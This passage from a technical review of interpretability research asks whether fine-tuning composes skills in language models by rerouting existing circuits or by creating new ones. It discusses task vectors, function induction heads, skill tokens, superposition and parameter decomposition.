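| Synonym in German | 60 | 78 |

The trained vectors show that the frozen model could do better than the sums suggested. The synonym results probably don't reflect composition. The separate vectors scored 35 per cent on synonyms and 80 per cent on French translation, so two independent steps would succeed about 28 per cent of the time, far below 64 per cent. Translating the original word directly may often give an acceptable answer. The antonym results are more convincing, because a direct translation would be wrong. Even there, the order of the two steps hardly matters, since the French antonym of a translated word is usually the translation of its antonym.

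Sums of this kind also occur outside frozen networks. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar analogies between sets of adapted weights, so finding that two skills add up neatly is weak evidence about whether training has changed the weights.

### The limits of a single vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a reason why one vector may be too little. They studied task vectors, a close relative of function vectors that researchers take from the whole residual stream at one token. In a simplified transformer, such a vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. The network can then learn only a matrix of the form

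W = abᵀ

which turns every input into some multiple of a. If W has to turn x into y and also y into x, both must be multiples of a, and the only solutions are y = x and y = −x.

The behaviour of a frozen Llama-7B largely fits this prediction. Task vectors changed letters from lower to upper case with 91 per cent accuracy and from upper to lower with 99 per cent. When the task was to switch the case of any letter, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, because the model gave the right letter but chose the case almost at random. With ordinary examples in the prompt, it made no errors. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a fixed vector cannot reproduce the effect of examples, which varies with the question.

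Chaining skills adds a further problem because the model needs different instructions at different moments. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from Google's Gemma 3 models. Some vectors covered only one part of a longer task, and their influence faded as the model moved to the next part. When a task required chaining several parts or keeping a count, the relevant information was spread over more of the prompt. A task vector's failure to produce a composed skill is therefore weak evidence that a frozen model can't compose, especially if the model succeeds when given examples.

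### Addition with an extra step

The clearest case of composition inside a frozen network is a task where the model sees examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then has to complete "3+3=". To follow the pattern, it must add 3 and 3 to get the bridge value, 6, and then add one to get 7. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found that all six language models they tested could do this to some extent, and that the best were almost perfect with eight examples, even though the task is probably very rare in pretraining data.

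The researchers used path patching to trace the extra "+1" step in Gemma 2 9B. At the equals sign of each example, early layers compute the ordinary sum. In "1+1=3", that sum is 2, but the next token is 3. On the researchers' account, one group of attention heads records the discrepancy at that token. A second group, the function induction heads, attends to the earlier answers from the final equals sign and carries the "+1" to that position. A third group, in the last two layers, helps determine the output.

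With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs from a prompt containing ordinary sums. After this change, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The model could evidently still add, and the six heads had only changed what happened to the sum.

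The researchers next added the heads' outputs to a prompt that repeated numbers, "2=2, 3=". Each head contributed part of the extra step. One favoured the next digit up, another suppressed the original digit, and a third favoured all larger digits. Together, nine heads changed the answer from 3 to 4. The same mechanism also took part in base-8 addition and in a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet.

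Here the order of the steps comes from the order of the layers. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the heads that Todd and colleagues found are all below layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that late heads take over when the task has a late step. The ordinary sum is already available by those layers.

This is good evidence that a network can compose by routing alone, at least when the second step is a small adjustment to the first. It also limits what training would need to add, but training might add more. A model fine-tuned on off-by-one sums might strengthen these heads, or it might memorise a new addition table. In Wang and colleagues' two-hop networks, training built a second copy of knowledge the network already had.

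### New tokens for new skills

Researchers can also train new input vectors instead of adding a vector in the middle of the network. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) represent a skill as 20 learned input vectors, called skill tokens, which replace the skill's name in the prompt. Training the tokens leaves all the model's weights frozen.

The researchers first fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on seven operations on digits, alone and in chains of up to three. The operations included sorting, adding one to each digit, and a parity operation that turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0. They then froze the model and trained tokens for two new operations. One moves the last digit to the front, and the other reverses parity, turning odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1. The training data combined each new operation with all but one of the old operations,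 and the researchers held that one back for testing.

On pairs that included the held-back operation, accuracy with the tokens averaged 85 per cent for reversed parity and 72 per cent for the digit shift. Prompt tuning, which trained the same number of vectors but put them at the start of the prompt, generalised less well. Low-rank adapters did worst, although all three methods were nearly perfect on familiar combinations.

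The adapters had about 2.9 million trainable parameters and the skill tokens had 17,920, so the adapters had far more room to memorise particular combinations. Sets of more than 20 skill-token vectors also generalised less well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that changing the weights harms composition, and a much smaller adapter would make it fairer.

The tokens also had to practise composition. Berthon and colleagues trained some of them on the new operation alone, using the same number of examples. For reversed parity, accuracy in per cent on pairs with each held-back operation was:

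| Held-back operation | Tokens trained on the skill alone | Tokens trained on chains of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 99 | 89 |
| Parity | 95 | 91 |
| Sort ascending | 15 | 73 |
| Sort descending | 6 | 80 |
| Add one | 0 | 88 |
| Subtract one | 0 | 86 |

The first two rows don't require composition. Combining reversed parity with ordinary parity, in either order, gives the same result as reversed parity alone, so a model that ignores the ordinary parity instruction still gets the answer right. Over the other four rows, accuracy averaged about 5 per cent for tokens trained alone and 82 per cent for tokens trained in chains. The frozen weights could compose the skill, but only when its tokens had a form that worked alongside other instructions.

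Tokens trained separately for the two new operations also worked when combined, and did much better than a prompt with up to 100 examples of each. In a test with ordinary language, combining separately trained tokens for two kinds of argument led Llama 3.2 3B to write short texts that usually contained both.

These successes depend on earlier training. Before freezing the small model, the researchers trained it on half a million examples of chained operations, so its general ability to compose came from changes to its weights. Reversed parity may not have needed a new computation either, because adding one to each digit and then applying ordinary parity gives the same answer (472 becomes 583, then 101). The tokens may only have triggered a chain of two operations the model already knew. Berthon and colleagues acknowledge that learned tokens work only when the weights already contain the necessary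 circuits.

### Examples of the separate skills

A prompt can also teach each skill by example and leave the model to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 open models, using symbols to mark the skills. A star before two words means that each should be replaced with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash after two words means that they should be swapped, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". With both symbols, "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompts mixed examples of each skill with a few examples of the composite.

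More examples of the separate skills usually made the models worse at combining them. Going from 2 to 30 examples per skill lowered Llama-13B's average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. More examples of the composite task helped. Many wrong answers applied only one skill, and with more examples of opposites, the models more often gave only the opposites. The models seemed to match the question to whichever examples looked similar, regardless of whether those examples showed the whole task or only part of it.

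Much of this matching depended on the symbols. When Liu and colleagues used different symbols in the composite examples than in the question, the number of separate examples made little difference.

Writing out the steps did not reliably solve the problem. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as the first step. It should then have swapped the words to get "Disrespect Shrink", but it wrote "Respect Grow", which applies both skills. The model had the correct bridge value in its text but chose the wrong operation for the second step.

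The researchers then labelled the steps. An example of opposites now had the form "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", and an example of swapping had question marks in the first position. With 30 examples per skill and two of the composite, the 12 models averaged 64 per cent accuracy without written steps, 67 per cent with ordinary steps and 73 per cent with labelled ones. Ten of the models did best with labels, but labels did not help the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most of these models are old, and the researchers did not test the strongest ones available at the time.

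Yuan and colleagues' model made similar mistakes before RL training on pairs of functions. If labels can correct some of these errors in a frozen model, training doesn't need to rebuild the skills to correct them. But the labels tell the model where each skill belongs in the chain, and a trained model has to work that out from the question. The success of labelled prompts doesn't show whether it can do so with components it had before training.

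## Whether new and rerouted circuits can be told apart

Most of the evidence so far depends on distinguishing an old component that receives new input from a new component. The two are hard to tell apart in a trained network because many circuits share the same weights, and one change to those weights can count as a new connection or a new component, depending on how a researcher divides up the network.

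### Superposition

A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that can fit grows exponentially with n. A network in superposition uses this room to represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

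Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading along the direction of an absent neighbour gives 0.31 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero removes this error, but it also reduces the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, their errors add up to 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the correction. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

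### Circuits that share neurons

Networks can also compute in this compressed form. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied layers that compute the logical AND of every pair of features. If each feature is 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute one AND:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m features, so with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

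Hänni and colleagues' construction needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are active. A later layer tests whether features 1 and 2 are both active by averaging the neurons that read both. Suppose there are three such neurons, which read {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 8} and {1, 2, 9}. If only features 1 and 2 are active, each neuron outputs 1 and the average is 1. If only features 1 and 5 are active, the first neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the average is a third when it should be 0. Such errors become smaller with more neurons per pair.

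A layer of this kind can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons. When the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log m. When the inputs are in superposition, the abstract gives roughly m^(2/3) neurons and one of the theorems gives √m, leaving out logarithmic factors. Both are far below the number of pairs. The results hold for large m and a fixed limit on how many features are active at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that for some families of tasks, a network that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the results.

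The neuron that reads {1, 2, 5} belongs to three circuits: 1 AND 2, 1 AND 5, and 2 AND 5. If training makes the model start to use 2 AND 5, the change looks like rerouting, because a later layer has to average a different set of neurons but no weight in this layer changes.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights almost always makes the AND of every pair readable. If a computation counts as present whenever a later layer could read it, an untrained network already performs all these ANDs, and training could never add one. That definition is too broad to be useful, and a stricter one would count a computation as present only if the rest of the network uses its result. But then connecting an existing result to a later layer would create a new mechanism, even though that connection is the standard example of rerouting.

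### One update with two descriptions

The same ambiguity affects even the simplest change to a weight matrix. To answer the question about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, suppose that an attention head carries the result of the first lookup to the end of the prompt. Among the values the head carries, John Lennon has the direction v, which has length 1. A later layer knows whom Lennon married, but it recognises him only by another direction, u. The head's output matrix W does not turn v into u, so the model fails. Training then changes the matrix to

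W′ = W + uvᵀ

The added matrix has rank one, because it responds to a single input direction and writes a single output direction. For any input x, it changes the head's output by

u(v · x)

If x contains Lennon at strength 1, then v · x = 1, so the head writes u and the later layer retrieves Yoko Ono. If x has no component along v, the output stays the same.

This update can be described as a new edge between two old components. The earlier lookup still finds Lennon and the later lookup still finds his wife, but the later lookup now receives the earlier one's result. The update can also be described as a new component that detects the representation of Lennon in one form and writes it in another, which no part of the network did before. Both descriptions refer to the same weights and predict the same output for every input, so no experiment on the model can decide between them.

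A stricter definition of rerouting doesn't help tell new circuits from rerouted ones, because training can create an edge only by changing one of the components it connects. Here, the head's output for Lennon has changed. If rerouting requires every component to keep exactly the same function, no weight update that affects the output counts as rerouting, and only changing the input to a frozen network does.

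Superposition complicates this further because the directions for different people can overlap. Suppose Paul McCartney has a direction w, also of length 1, whose cosine with v is 0.2. When McCartney appears at strength 1, v · w = 0.2, so the head writes 0.2u. The later layer then receives a fifth of the signal it gets for Lennon. If its threshold is 0.5, it won't respond to this signal. But if McCartney appears at strength 3, the signal reaches 0.6, and the model may answer that he married Ono.

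Training could avoid this error by using v − 0.2w in place of v. This direction gives 0 for McCartney and 0.96 for Lennon, so the response to Lennon is only slightly weaker. But a head with 64 dimensions has no direction at right angles to 64 independent features, so some overlap is unavoidable in a model that represents thousands of people. The new connection therefore runs strongly from Lennon and weakly from many other people, and the researcher's cut-off determines how many edges it appears to contain.

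Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, studied a network that stored five features in two dimensions. When they moved the weights in the direction associated with one feature, the output for that feature changed most, but the outputs for overlapping features also changed slightly. They argue that circuits in real models probably share weights too, because a network could hold far fewer circuits if each had a separate direction in weight space.

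### How the unit affects the verdict

Whether the Lennon update looks new depends on the unit of comparison.

| Unit | What a researcher would find | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Head or MLP layer | The same components, with a stronger edge between them | Rerouting |
| Neuron | Old neurons in the later layer, active on a new kind of question | Rerouting |
| Feature | Two old features, one of them in a new place | Rerouting, unless a crosscoder lists the moved feature as new |
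| Direction in the weights | A rank-one matrix that was absent before | New mechanism |

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the unit matters when the weights do not change. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. Each circuit contained the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units. Each task's circuit contained the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half its examples.

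When the units were heads and MLP layers, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 3.9 per cent when the units were neurons. The circuits of larger units were consistent but not specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own (the average difference was 0.7 percentage points). Neuron circuits were much more specific, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy far more than removing another task's.

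Comparing heads and layers before and after training is therefore likely to show mostly the same circuit, whatever the model has learned. This may partly explain why edges seemed to change more than nodes in some fine-tuning studies. A comparison of neurons is likely to show large differences, because even two examples of the same task have few neurons in common.

The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani scored the units with a gradient-based method and a related one called relevance patching, and changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For heads and layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an intersection over union of only 0.23, while the gradient method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

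### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed unit and a fixed standard of success, a network may contain many equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR). The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own.

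The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Exclusive or can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two versions need different intermediate results. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations of one small network. Intervening on the neurons did not single out one explanation. Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons so that intervening on a step always had the same effect as intervening on its matched neurons, and both algorithms had such matches.

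As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, partly because two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the task rules out few interpretations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations for each gate, although there was no clear further decrease beyond four gates. More demanding tasks may therefore rule out more interpretations without necessarily leaving only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

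Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the consequences in five language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The team extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. Edges found with one group of words also worked for the others, even though the circuits looked specialised by word frequency and those for rare words were larger. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

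To check that they could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the network to copy from the prompt, and another to answer from memory. In the six networks where removing components had already confirmed that the rules used different parts, the circuits differed in both structure and function. Structural differences can therefore reflect separate mechanisms, but a researcher has to run each circuit under the other's conditions to tell whether they do.

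*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies a task closer to composition, using two-hop chains such as *The Lion King* → Simba → Scar in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first hop. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the bridge value (Simba in this example) above the final answer (Scar). Twelve random neurons never had this effect.

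Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. One to eight neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the chain and model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. If the model relied on one such subset before training and the other afterward, a comparison of neurons would show an entirely different circuit, although the effect on the answer was the same.

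The neurons may carry more than the bridge value, however, because giving them activations from a different chain also considerably weakened the preference for the right answer. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but giving them values from other questions barely affected it. Those neurons supplied a nearly constant signal with no detectable information about the city. A head or neuron can likewise matter to a composed answer without carrying information from one skill to the other.

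### Fixing the method in advance

Researchers can limit these problems by choosing the unit, the extraction method and the cut-off before they see the results. They can also extract the circuit several times from each checkpoint and keep only the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

This makes the comparison reproducible, but it does not make the circuit unique, since all 85 of Méloux and colleagues' circuits met the same standard. It also does not justify the choice of unit. The remaining question is whether the circuit found with a given unit and method differs more before and after training than it does between repeated measurements.

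### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, which are meant to serve as the units. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for these parts. They should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A part can span several heads or occupy only a small fraction of one, so the researcher does not have to choose between heads and neurons.

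The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, selected the parts that most influenced the network's output for each input. Apollo Research reports that it mostly recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. The stochastic version uses rank-one parts and trains a second network to predict which of them the first network needs for each input. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the earlier methods as too brittle and computationally demanding to use beyond toy models. Chrisman and colleagues instead look for directions in weight space that can rebuild the gradients for individual examples. Their method worked well on toy networks, but their results for a real transformer are preliminary.

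Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were able to decompose a whole language model, although a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The method searches for the most harmful way to switch off supposedly unnecessary parts and trains the decomposition to withstand it. For each token, the model needed an average of 205 of the about 10,000 parts in use. Many attention parts spanned several heads, so comparing heads would have split them.

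The decomposition was far from exact. When the researchers kept only the parts it identified as necessary for each token, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its pretraining. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that drastically changed the model's output when removed.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, but they evaluated their method on one matrix from each. They point out that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not show which one the model uses. Their method therefore ties each part to a feature in the model's activations. In this scheme v_c is what a part reads and u_c is what it writes, and the strength of the connection from part 1 to part 2 depends on

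u₁ · v₂

as well as on how often the two are active together.

### Old ends and new pairings

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a decomposition to interpret training. Each update would be a mixture of changes to existing parts and new parts that no combination of the old ones could produce. The Lennon example reveals a complication. The similarity between two rank-one matrices uvᵀ and u′v′ᵀ is

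(u · u′)(v · v′)

Suppose one existing part of the head reads v but writes something unrelated to u, and another writes u but reads something unrelated to v. The update has zero similarity to both, so it would count as completely new even though the head already reads v and writes u.

A better test is to check the two ends of the update separately. If an earlier part of the network already writes v and a later part already reads u, the update joins existing parts, which is rerouting in a useful sense. If nothing read u before training, the network also needed a new part to read it. If training had to add a second copy of the fact about Lennon's marriage to the upper layers, as in Wang and colleagues' two-hop network, the new parts would have to store facts as well as pass them on.

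The matches would have to be close to be strong evidence, with cosines of 0.9, for example. A cosine of 0.2 would mean little, because the nearest of 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions (the width of Bushnaq and colleagues' model) would have a cosine of about 0.15 with u.

The result would still depend on the decomposition. If eight circuits all write to u, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ

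This is a single rank-one matrix, so a new circuit could be merged into an existing part. Bushnaq and colleagues discourage this by penalising parts that are active too often. According to a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, the method also could not separate circuits that are always active together. A connection that is active only when both skills are might therefore end up in the same part as one of them.

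If these problems can be solved, the remaining question is whether training joined existing parts or created parts with new ends. Bushnaq and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both leave the comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning to future work. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, takes a small step towards it. The project fine-tuned Bushnaq and colleagues' model through selected parts, and performance improved when the training used only one existing part, associated with German. This kind of training modifies an existing part by design, so it could test whether existing parts are enough for composition.

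### Comparing algorithms

Another approach is to test whether two models use the same algorithm, regardless of their parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) does this without describing the algorithm. The method creates variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the task, then compares internal representations. A score close to 1 means that model A resembles model B as closely as it resembles its own variants, so the two probably use the same algorithm. A score of 0 means that each model is always closer to its own variants.

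To test the method, Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of their algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The method's results also agreed with earlier work that found different circuits in two families of language models on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

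Applied to composition, this method could show whether a trained model computes g(f(x)) by performing f and then g, or by a shortcut such as copying the last letter twice. It could also show whether f and g still work as they did in the base model. It could not show whether the circuits involved existed before training, because two networks trained from different random starting points can run the same algorithm even though neither got its circuits from the other. The base model also fails to compute g(f(x)), so it may have no successful procedure to compare with the trained model's.

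### Degrees of novelty

The score of 0.43 between different sorting algorithms is a reason to treat novelty as a matter of degree. In the Lennon example, a single rank-one matrix connects two large bodies of existing knowledge. In the two-hop network, training had to store thousands of facts a second time. Calling both "new mechanisms" hides how much more the second one added.

A natural measure is the amount of information needed to describe the trained model to someone who already has the base model. The 13-parameter adapters limit this amount, at least for arithmetic that the model could already do fairly well. But the measure depends on how the change is described, since a change that is short to state in terms of heads may be long in terms of rank-one parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general measure of how simple a part of a network's computation is.

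Comparisons under one measure can still be informative, for example between RL on single functions and RL on pairs. The remaining question is how much training had to add, and that amount can be interpreted only by comparing it with others measured the same way.

### Whether the skills change together

Méloux and colleagues also consider a more practical view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict and control a model. On this view, the difference between a new circuit and a rerouted one matters if it affects behaviour. One such effect should be that, if the composed skill uses the same circuits as the separate skill, a change to one carries over to the other.

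Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it gives a different year for Michelle's birth when asked directly. If the two-hop question "In what year was Barack's wife born?" relies on the same stored fact, its answer should change too. In Wang and colleagues' grokked network, the upper layers store a separate copy of the fact, so editing the copy in the lower layers should leave the two-hop answer unchanged. Similarly, if training a model to give func_16 a new meaning also changed the answers to func_2(func_16(x)), that would be evidence that the chain uses the same skill.

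Such a test does not require a unique circuit or agreement on the unit of analysis, so it works whether the connection between the skills is counted as an edge or a component. It has to allow for spillover, because superposition can make an edit affect unrelated skills that share weights. An edit to func_16 should therefore change the model's answers much more on chains that contain func_16 than on chains that do not. Those answers should also change in the way expected from the edit, because if the model just gets worse at every chain, the edit may have caused only general damage.
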